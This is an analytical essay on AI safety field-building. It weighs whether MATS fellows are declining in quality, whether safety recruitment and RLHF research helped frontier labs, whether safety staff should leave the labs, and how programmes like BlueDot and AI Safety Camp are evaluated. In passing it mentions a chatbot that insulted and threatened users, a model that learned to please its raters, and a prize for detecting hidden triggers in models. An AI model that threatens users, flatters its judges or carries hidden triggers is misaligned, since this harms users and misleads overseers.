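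A reader objected that divided groups are usually easier to capture, citing the conquistadors, who exploited conflicts between peoples in the Americas. Habryka answered that AI safety has the disadvantages of both united and divided groups. People follow whoever has the most prestige at the time, but no institution can hold those leaders accountable. He said he would feel better if the field had formal membership, journals or something like courts. His argument therefore supports a better-organized field as much as a smaller one. The parables explain the danger well, but they can't show how often growing fields go wrong this way.

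### Are MATS fellows getting worse?

The sharpest dispute about quality came in the 2025 discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse. He said that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. He thought recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than their predecessors but contributed less to the field.

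Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had improved. He thought Habryka's "half" was wrong. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but he thought this was good.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence for Kidd's view, because it mostly measures how many people apply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0 (summer 2026). As Habryka pointed out, a more prestigious programme also attracts more people who are mainly good at getting into programmes.

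Mentors' ratings are more useful. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unsigned working analysis, compares four cohorts from about 2024 to early 2026:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

These figures don't fit the steady improvement Kidd described or the continuous decline Habryka described. Ratings were flat across the three cohorts before the dispute and somewhat higher in the one after it, although the rating methods changed between cohorts and mentors' expectations may have changed too. Habryka suspected that ratings had not fallen because more mentors now want machine learning skill and little else, and Kidd agreed that many mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research.

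The ratings cover research skills, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the analysis combines them into one score for each cohort. Separate scores for safety knowledge would be more relevant to Habryka's complaint, though still imperfect, because mentors tend to rate a fellow high or low on everything at once (MATS, 2026).

Rising coding-test scores offer little support for Kidd's argument. In three cohorts, the scores helped predict who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. High scorers tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission. That may be a side effect of selection, because applicants admitted with weak coding scores probably had other strengths, such as strong motivation.

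A participant in MATS cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 called Habryka's remark "sadly somewhat true", since some fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But the participant believed most fellows were very concerned about it, and guessed that quality had fallen only slightly. Habryka's "half" therefore looks like an exaggeration, but he was probably right that the programme selects less for understanding of the risk than it once did. MATS could check by asking every cohort to explain the main arguments without AI help, and having people grade the answers without knowing which cohort wrote them.

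### What would count as dilution

A fall in average quality isn't always bad. Suppose 100 researchers write 5 excellent papers a year, and after the field triples in size, 300 researchers write 10. The number of excellent papers per researcher has fallen by a third, but the total has doubled. The extra people do harm only if they hinder better work, for example by taking up reviewers' time or winning grants that better projects needed. Kidd similarly thought that connectors, the people who come up with new research agendas, had become a smaller share of MATS fellows but had generally grown in number.

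The average can also rise while the best work becomes rarer. One commenter guessed that the early cohorts, who had joined an obscure field out of interest, were a little weaker on average but included more exceptional people. The participant in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 remembered more very impressive people and more very incompetent people in the earlier one. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but they show why an average rating can't settle the question.

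Several tests would be more informative:

- Independent teams could try to replicate a random sample of safety papers from each year. A falling success rate would be strong evidence of dilution.
- Researchers could check how often later safety work builds on papers from each year, comparing papers of the same age. Citations alone can mislead, since easy and popular topics attract a lot of them.
- Experienced researchers could pick the best work of each year without seeing names or dates, to find out whether the amount of excellent work is growing.
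- Employers could give the same work test to applicants every year and publish the scores.

Nobody seems to have done any of these for the whole field. MATS has publication rates by cohort, but they are no substitute because recent fellows have had less time to publish. Employers say they have left jobs unfilled, which suggests that hiring standards haven't collapsed, so any dilution may be greater among trainees than among staff. Silva and Oduro counted few papers on scheming and control, which fits the worry about easy problems but doesn't show that easier work displaced harder work. Dilution is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed worry.

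### Ways to grow with less risk

Funders can tie growth to the supply of mentors. If each senior can supervise r juniors, the fastest annual growth a field can sustain is the cube root of (1 + r), minus 1. With two juniors per senior, that is 44%. If only half of the seniors are willing to mentor, the average drops to one junior per senior and the limit to 26%. Losing 10% of staff each year would lower these limits to 30% and 13%. Technical research has been growing by between 20% and 30% a year, which is close enough to the limit that funders should pay experienced people to mentor before they pay for many more places.

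MATS already ties its growth to mentors to some extent. *MATS mentor selection* describes how, for winter 2024–25, advisers rated potential mentors and helped decide how many fellows each would get. MATS added fewer mentors and fellows than it had hoped, accepting only 77 fellows. Tying growth to mentors protects supervision, but gives current mentors more say over what newcomers work on, which could make deference worse.

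A separate track could offset that. One applicant without a technical background struggled to find a MATS mentor who would let a newcomer spend the time thinking, writing and being challenged. A programme could reserve a few places for this kind of work and judge participants by the quality of their questions, without expecting a paper after three months. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, connectors often start organizations and research agendas, so even a few successes could be worth a lot. Most of these places would probably produce nothing visible, which is a reason to keep the track small.

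Better filtering of research would let the field accept more people and ignore more of their work. Journals, prizes for replication and good literature reviews would help, and would make it less rewarding to publish flashy results on easy problems. But reviewing takes time from senior researchers, who already have too little for mentoring. Filtering research also doesn't filter the people who produce it, and they will go on to hire, advise governments and speak for the field.

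Entry requirements work better for excluding clearly unsuitable applicants than for ranking good ones, because application data predict performance poorly. Habryka wants programmes to select for motivation, because they can't control what fellows do afterwards. Others reply that someone can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction, and that applicants can easily learn the expected answers if programmes test their beliefs.

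A test of understanding seems easier to defend than a test of belief, because a sceptic can pass it. Requiring a course would be even simpler. The participant who attended both cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 had to take an online course on the basics of AI safety before 4.0 but not before 8.0. If MATS reintroduced the course, it might take each fellow about a week, and with about 18 applicants for every place, MATS would easily find people willing to take it.

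## Whether recruitment strengthens the companies building AI

The most obvious way recruitment can strengthen the frontier labs is that some people who go through AI safety programmes end up making AI more powerful. Safety researchers at a lab can also improve its products, and their presence can make the company look responsible. People worried about AI risk also founded or financed several of the leading labs.

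### Recruits who take capabilities jobs

A programme can afford to lose some recruits to capabilities research if enough of the others do useful safety work. Suppose one capabilities hire does h times as much harm as one safety hire does good. The programme comes out ahead if:

safety hires ÷ capabilities hires > h

In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kidd reported that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. He estimated that it would take about 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel the good done by one new safety researcher, though he didn't think 10 was crazy. MATS's 2023 estimate was 5 to 10. The table applies these estimates, and some more pessimistic ones, to eight safety hires and one capabilities hire.

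| Capabilities hires that cancel one safety hire | h | Net value, in safety hires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Kidd, 2026) | 0.01 | +7.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +7.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | +7.8 |
| 1 | 1 | +7 |
| One-eighth | 8 | 0 |
| One-tenth | 10 | −2 |

Kidd estimates that MATS exceeds the test's threshold by a factor of 800, but if h is 10, the programme does more harm than good. The result depends almost entirely on h, which nobody has measured.

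In 2023, MATS argued for a low h on the grounds that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy discoveries left. A reader of Bergal's post argued from the sizes of the two fields, using invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sends 500 people to each side changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. One hire enlarges the safety field by 0.1% but the capabilities field by only 0.01%. That would make h about 0.1, but only if a 1% gain in safety research exactly offsets a 1% gain in capabilities, and there is no particular reason to think it does.

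Both arguments are about the median capabilities researcher, but a MATS graduate hired by a frontier lab is probably far from the median. If such a person speeds up dangerous AI as much as 50 median researchers, the 2023 estimate of 5 becomes an h of 10, and MATS fails. On Kidd's newer estimate, the graduate would have to match 1,000 median researchers for MATS to fail. That is hard to believe of a typical hire, but believable of someone who leads a successful training effort.

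The eight-to-one ratio may also worsen as alumni get older. An earlier MATS alumni survey found 49% working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of 35 to 1. The two ratios may not use the same categories, and 1.4% is only one person in seventy, so a few people could account for much of the change. But people change jobs, and a programme that records only the first one will miss anyone who joins a capabilities team three years later.

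The effect of the programme depends on what its participants would have done without it. In 2023 MATS believed that most of them would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical participant was already a graduate student in a technical subject. If the one capabilities hire in nine would have joined a lab regardless, MATS did little harm by training them. A safety hire who would otherwise have taken a capabilities job helps in two ways, because the field gains a safety researcher and the lab loses someone. With h at 10, diverting one of the eight safety hires in this way raises the total from −2 to +8.

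Drawing people away from capabilities work is a strong reply to the pessimists, because it does more good the more harmful that work is. The reply is weaker if labs easily replace the people they lose, although in that case an extra capabilities hire also does less harm. The worrying case is a programme that mainly takes people who would have done safety research anyway. If MATS caused only two of the eight safety careers, but did cause the capabilities career, it does net harm once h, the harm of one capabilities career relative to the good of one safety career, exceeds 2.

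### Safety research that improves the product

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, disputes the break-even rule's assumption that every safety hire is a gain. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI's capabilities, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result.

The main example in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. He hoped to move on to more elaborate methods in which AI systems would help people judge that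 work.

OpenAI's researchers soon applied RLHF to language models. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei led the push to make those models larger, partly because he thought safety research needed more capable models to study. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this. In 2021 John Schulman's team was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

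Something similar happened at the other two companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. So by 2022, people who said they were working on safety had helped build chatbots at all three companies.

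In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the simple solution and seen how it fails. He also thinks that others would soon have developed RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. His "wild guess" is that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the comments, he concedes to critics that he could have waited, because the more elaborate methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, and that he is more worried about safety-minded people having helped to train large language models at all.

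Ngo thought the claim about imitation was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, in which people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a model more than 100 times its size trained without it. He later accepted that this comparison might be misleading, because the small model had learned to please the same kind of people who were judging it. Oliver Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023 and seemed to have been trained without RLHF. This example seems to support Habryka, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

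Habryka and Christiano also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks and Christiano said 1 to 4. Their views were closer than they first seemed, since both accepted that ChatGPT might have added about $10 billion to that year's global investment in AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed language models by the time GPT-4 was released, 15 weeks later. If he was right, the effect could have been at most about as large as Habryka's upper figure. But GPT-4 was also an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so this limits only the effect of the ChatGPT launch and doesn't tell us what would have happened if alignment researchers had stayed away from language models altogether. A commenter on Ngo's essay thought the whole community had brought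 AI forward by two to four years at most.

Ngo focuses more on the reasoning than on the dates. A common argument was that rapid progress now would use up the easy gains, making later progress slower and safer. People applied it to better algorithms, more investment and more public attention, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would hold AI back. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise highly capable AI, defended much of the research in a long reply but agreed that these arguments look bad in retrospect.

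Marks defends alignment work by arguing that it has also made AI safer. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people monitor it. Ngo agreed that some things had gone better than expected but put most of that down to luck. Ngo also softened the charge against RLHF, writing that it might have been "a reasonable bet at the time", after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised one of the early papers.

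On this evidence, RLHF made chatbots much easier to sell, but nobody has shown that it changed the date of dangerous AI by more than a few months. Field-builders should still stop counting every safety job as a full gain. If speeding up AI cancels half the value of each safety hire, eight hires are worth only four, and MATS would fail once h passed 4 instead of 8.

The discount should depend on the topic. A researcher who commented on Ngo's essay had tested a range of safety benchmarks and found that scores on about half of them correlated closely with general capability. Work on those benchmarks may mostly measure or improve general capability. A programme could apply the same check to the projects it offers and favour those that a lab wouldn't fund on its own.

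### Lending the labs credibility

A safety researcher can help a lab without improving any product. Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that leading labs that look serious about safety find it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff said that in about 2018, researchers were advised to answer questions about extinction risk by calling it alarmism from science fiction and adding that DeepMind's AI would be safe because the company had a team of experts working on that. This is one person's memory, and that person says the policy improved after months of internal argument. But if the account is accurate, DeepMind was using its safety team to reassure people about a danger that members of the team took seriously.

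Marks imagined a recruiter telling a capabilities researcher that joining Anthropic would indirectly support Marks's safety work. Ngo agreed that this was part of the problem. Safety researchers can't easily prevent such recruiting, because better research makes the recruiter's pitch more persuasive.

Safety staff can also take credibility away from the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said in the announcement, reproduced by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the same words from an outsider might not have made the news. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling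 with our lives'*, the warning differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it.

In reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit of the Prague research group ACS described an awkward incentive in which people get little credit for staying out of capabilities work. He argued that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, but if Kokotajlo had been wiser, he might never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's own group discussed several ways to make language models more capable. They decided not to publish them and got almost no credit for it. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until this year.

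Ngo admits that he gets more attention because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. But it would be a mistake to advise newcomers to join a lab so that their later resignation will attract attention. Ngo thinks most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at dealing with pressure from powerful people, and many more employees help the company with their names and, unlike Coxon, never say anything in public.

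### Labs that came out of the community

The most serious charge is that people worried about AI risk helped to create the companies they now worry about.

- **DeepMind.** Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, where he and his co-founder Shane Legg both spoke. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. Legg had been an early participant on LessWrong and had given talks on the dangers of AI.
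- **OpenAI.** Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped start it in 2015, partly because they didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop advanced AI safely. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 came with a seat on the board for its head, Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit says it received only about $130 million in donations, so the grant may have been nearly a quarter of the total.
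- **Anthropic.** All seven founders came from OpenAI. They included Amodei and Chris Olah, co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round.

The link is weakest for DeepMind, whose founders might well have found another rich investor. It is strongest for Anthropic, which got its founders, much of its early staff and most of its first money from people who cared about AI risk. None of these founders had been through anything like MATS, though. They were established scientists and entrepreneurs, and the community gave them introductions, money and a reason to build AI themselves.

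A reader of Bergal's post argued that if field-building is blamed for the companies building AI, it has probably done far more harm than good. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that such a broad accounting of the harm must also include the benefits. The same community worked on AI safety for years before it was fashionable, and it is now one of the few places people look for guidance on what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI.

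Bergal largely agreed, and thought that without the community, AI would have arrived somewhat later but people would have faced the risks "more blindly". Bergal doubted that the world would have used the extra time well. Bergal also expects recruitment to speed up AI much less in future than it may have in the past, because so many people and so much money are entering the industry for other reasons.

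Bergal funds field-building and so has a stake in the answer, but the point about the future seems right. One more engineer, or even one more founder, matters less to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year than it did when the industry was a handful of small labs. The point about the past is much harder to judge, because neither side can say much about what would have happened if Google, Facebook and university labs had still built large models, a few years later, with hardly anybody inside them who had thought about the dangers.

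Habryka's other reply is more useful to a funder because it doesn't require settling what happened in the past. He thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. By this test, a fellowship that places most of its graduates at frontier labs deserves suspicion, even if they all have safety job titles.

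Programmes for founders need particular care, since a single bad outcome can outweigh everything else. If one participant in a thousand started a company that did as much harm as 2,000 safety careers do good, the expected harm per participant would equal the good done by two safety careers. Such a company is less likely now that frontier AI costs billions of dollars to build, but three have been founded in the past fifteen years.

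### What programmes do about it

MATS has relied mostly on selection, keeping its pay low and its application demanding. In 2023 it also advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety job boards and forums, and in online groups for people already interested, so that most applicants would care about the risk before they applied. This probably helped, but if Habryka is right that recent participants understand the risk less well, selection now offers less protection than it did.

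Job boards have a harder choice, because they can't select their readers. In 2023, Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its board listed product, IT support and software engineering jobs at AI labs while promising that staff had handpicked them to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs. When Ellen repeated the complaint on a public forum in early 2024, an 80,000 Hours staff member replied that safety research at a lab could do a lot of good, and that for some readers even a non-safety job there could be the best next step. He pointed to a long article that sets out both sides.

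The article urges people to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organization that might do great harm. But Ellen pointed out that many people will click on a job without reading the article, and suggested putting a link to the section on avoiding the downsides directly above the button that leads to the job. The link would be easy to add, and would be a good idea even if 80,000 Hours is right about the jobs.

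The usual argument for taking a lab job is that otherwise someone who cares less about safety will take it. One of Ellen's readers extended this to capabilities jobs, since colleagues may listen more to engineers who worry about AI than to the safety team, and those engineers may see more of what the company is building. Marks, who is in a better position to know, thinks this kind of influence is now weak because Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, so one more changes little. Marks also expects employees to have less leverage as AI takes over more of the research.

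Marks's career advice is surprisingly close to that of the labs' critics. He thinks speeding up a favourite company is very unlikely to be anyone's best option. He recommends METR, Redwood, the British and American government institutes and a few similar organizations, along with safety teams at AI companies. He also tells people to discuss any offer with someone outside the industry, because companies may exaggerate how much good the job would do.

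Ngo recommends that people who do join an AI company say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and later admit it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. A fellowship could, as part of its career advice, ask anyone with a lab offer to write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend. Someone who has written "I'll quit if the company drops its promise to pause" will find it harder to explain that change away.

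### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He didn't claim to have been wiser than the people he was writing to, which makes the letter harder to dismiss as a lecture.

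A few people had already done what he asked. Benton (2026), who had moved to METR a month earlier, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

Others had considered the question before Bengio's letter without calling for all researchers to leave the labs. Marks thought it plausible that safety researchers there should move to outside organizations, but preferred to decide case by case. A commenter on Ngo's essay thought most technical staff at Anthropic would have more impact at an independent or government evaluator.

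The strongest objection to Bengio is that some safety work can only happen inside AI companies. Outsiders can't fix a training run they don't know about, and they see unreleased models only when a company lets them. If one safety researcher leaves, the company can hire another, but if most of them leave together, the world's most capable AI systems will be controlled by people who weren't worried enough to go. A mass departure might frighten governments into acting, which may be worth the risk, but nobody can test that in advance.

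His advice therefore seems most convincing for people like Coxon, who worry about the danger while doing the work that creates it. It is also good advice for safety researchers who don't need a lab's private models, since they can do the same work at Redwood or a university without improving the lab's products or reputation. It is least convincing for people who test new models before release and have the authority to delay them.

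Field-builders can make it easier to leave the labs. Benton had METR to go to, but outside organizations have far fewer senior posts than the labs have safety staff. A funder who agrees with Bengio could pay for more of those posts and cover a few months' salary for people who need it while they look for a new job.

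## Measuring which programmes worked

A funder choosing between another fellowship and more senior posts outside the labs would want to know what earlier programmes achieved. Field-builders mostly report five kinds of figures.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Whether people want the programme | Whether anyone acted differently afterwards |
| Placements | Where participants ended up | Where they would have ended up anyway |
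| Self-reported influence | What people in the field remember as important | People who never entered, and faulty memories |
| Cost per new researcher | Whether a programme looks cheap or expensive | The quality of the researchers, and any time saved for others |
| Research output | Whether participants finish and publish work | Whether the work matters, and anything that isn't research |

The hard part is always measuring counterfactual impact. A programme can fill every place and all its graduates can find jobs in AI safety, even if they would have had the same careers without it.

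### Asking people what influenced them

The broadest evidence is a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which followed a similar one in 2020. Of the 329 people surveyed, 60% named something the team was funding among their four main influences. Other answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising.

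| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 5 | 2% |

The counts favour programmes that were old and large by 2022. MATS and BlueDot had only just started, so their low counts don't show that they failed. Atlas had 111 fellows in its first year, so six mentions would be a remarkably high rate, unless the team found several of those respondents through Atlas itself.

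Writing was more influential than the table suggests at first glance. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Scott Alexander and the blog *Cold Takes* together received 106 mentions, more than university groups did, although one person could name several authors. Funders can't easily use this finding, because a few authors account for most of the influence and nobody knows how to commission similarly influential writing.

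The ad hoc sample came partly through field-building organizations, and respondents who knew that a funder was asking may have thought first of its grantees. The team tries to correct for some of this bias when it uses the data. As a rough check, suppose a third of the respondents came through funded programmes and 90% of those named one. The figure for everyone else would then be 45%, which is still high, so biased sampling alone probably doesn't explain the result.

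Nearly all the respondents had entered the field or seemed likely to, which is harder to correct for. If most students interested in AI safety join a group when their university has one, many will later name the group, including those who would have entered the field without it. The answers also mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT.

### Following alumni

BlueDot offered 342 of 450 applicants a place on its 2022 alignment course, which cost £440 per student. In 2024 it followed up with all 342 by looking them up online and sending them a survey. BlueDot judged from the original applications that 18 of them had already been working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 were doing so more or less full time.

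Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 per newcomer and £7,500 for each of the 20.

Those 20 are 16% of the 123 who ended up in the field, so the 10% effect that 80,000 Hours assumed in its multiplier calculation is at least plausible. But ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up, and some people with no plans in January 2022 would have become interested in AI safety anyway. The 108 applicants who didn't get a place lived through the same two years, so their careers would help separate the effect of the course from that of the news, but BlueDot's analysis covers only the people it accepted. It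 also can't separate those who completed the course from those who dropped out, because BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022.

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni doing either kind of work could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

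Independent research is an ambiguous outcome because it often means living on a grant, sometimes from the same funders that paid for MATS. A programme that counts it as a placement will look successful even if no employer wants its graduates.

Among the survey's respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS, most commonly a post on LessWrong. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is a weak claim. The answers about what alumni valued are more useful for planning. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Good peers are easier to supply than good mentors, though they may come only because of the mentors. However, one respondent came away feeling out of place in the community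 and less interested in the work.

The latest MATS alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, probably from about a third of alumni. MATS warns that people doing well were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. About 64% of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort had published since the programme. The share was much lower for recent cohorts, who had had less time to publish.

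Some of the other 2025 results are hard to use. The breakdown for one cohort of 18 shows 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, which are very unlikely to both be right. MATS's written summary gives a more believable 50 to 80% or more at safety organizations. The summary also ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, but in the tally of answers, better skills had 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30 and connections 24. These differences are too small to support either ranking.

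MATS counts more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations from 446 fellows. It also tracks both for each fellow, but *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS's own analysis of that record, calls publication a narrow outcome. Someone who left MATS to found an organization or advise a government might score zero on this measure.

### How definitions move the figures

80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in full-time AI safety jobs. They would make up about nine-tenths of McAleese's total of 1,100 full-time equivalents, which is implausibly high.

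McAleese counted people at organizations known for AI safety, which missed many who do this work in universities and ordinary companies. The list also undercounted staff at some of the organizations it included. It gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 researchers, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. If the field was twice as large as McAleese estimated, BlueDot's share falls to 45%. If, in addition, only half of BlueDot's 1,000 would meet McAleese's definition, it falls to 23%.

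Small changes in wording matter too. When MATS announced its summer 2026 programme on one mailing list, it wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. Another version of the announcement gave about the same percentage for "alumni", with no cutoff date. The cutoff excludes the most recent graduates, who have had the least time to find a job.

Programmes also count many of the same people. Of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and many had probably taken an introductory course as well. If BlueDot, a student group and MATS each report the same researcher as a success, a funder who adds up their reports will count that researcher three times.

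### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

In 2023 the organizers of AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to find out what the camp had achieved. Sam Holton did the investigation, and Arb's assessment appeared in January 2024. Arb's two directors, who had both attended the camp, commented on a draft, as did the organizers.

Only 24 of 249 past participants answered Arb's survey. Four said the camp had been pivotal in their starting alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else felt that way. Because the survey was weak, Holton also looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight who had plausibly changed direction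 because of the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood.

From this, Holton estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organizers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants, so each additional researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. Holton's preferred range was $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, spent about $53,000 on a year's grant for someone to retrain as a safety researcher.

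This study is better than most because it started from a list of participants instead of a list of successes. But eight people is a small number, and Holton had to guess what each would have done without the camp. The cost also leaves out participants' time. If each of 100 participants spent 100 hours on the camp, they spent about five working years in total to produce five to ten researchers.

Ryan Kidd replied for MATS that a count of new researchers would miss most of what his programme does, which is to help people who might have entered the field anyway start sooner. This could be valuable, since ten people who each start a year earlier add as much work as one person who would never otherwise have joined and stays for ten years. But the effect is even harder to measure, because someone has to guess when each person would have started, and a programme can always claim to have saved its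 alumni some time.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) commissioned models that tried to compare very different programmes in a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them). The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula for one participant:

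QARYs = role × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the total for all its participants minus the total they would have produced without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Each would otherwise have worked on irrelevant topics, and will now spend 58 years on robustness. That makes 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. The full models add the remaining terms, and give these results:

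| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a doctoral student for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
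| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

CAIS estimated that a scientist could do 84 years' work in one year. It assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and would work on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness, then multiplied these to get 100 and discounted the result slightly for time and productivity. Several readers were confused by this, and one couldn't find the assumption of tenfold ability in the published code.

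The social event looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. At roughly $15 a guest, about 350 people came, and the model's estimated benefit averages 0.4 QARYs per guest. Center for AI Safety staff got this result by assuming that the event shifted guests' research very slightly towards safety for many years, and by counting each professor as ten scientists. They based the inputs on surveys of practitioners and their own judgment. Nobody had followed up to see whether the guests changed topic, and if they didn't, the benefit is close to zero.

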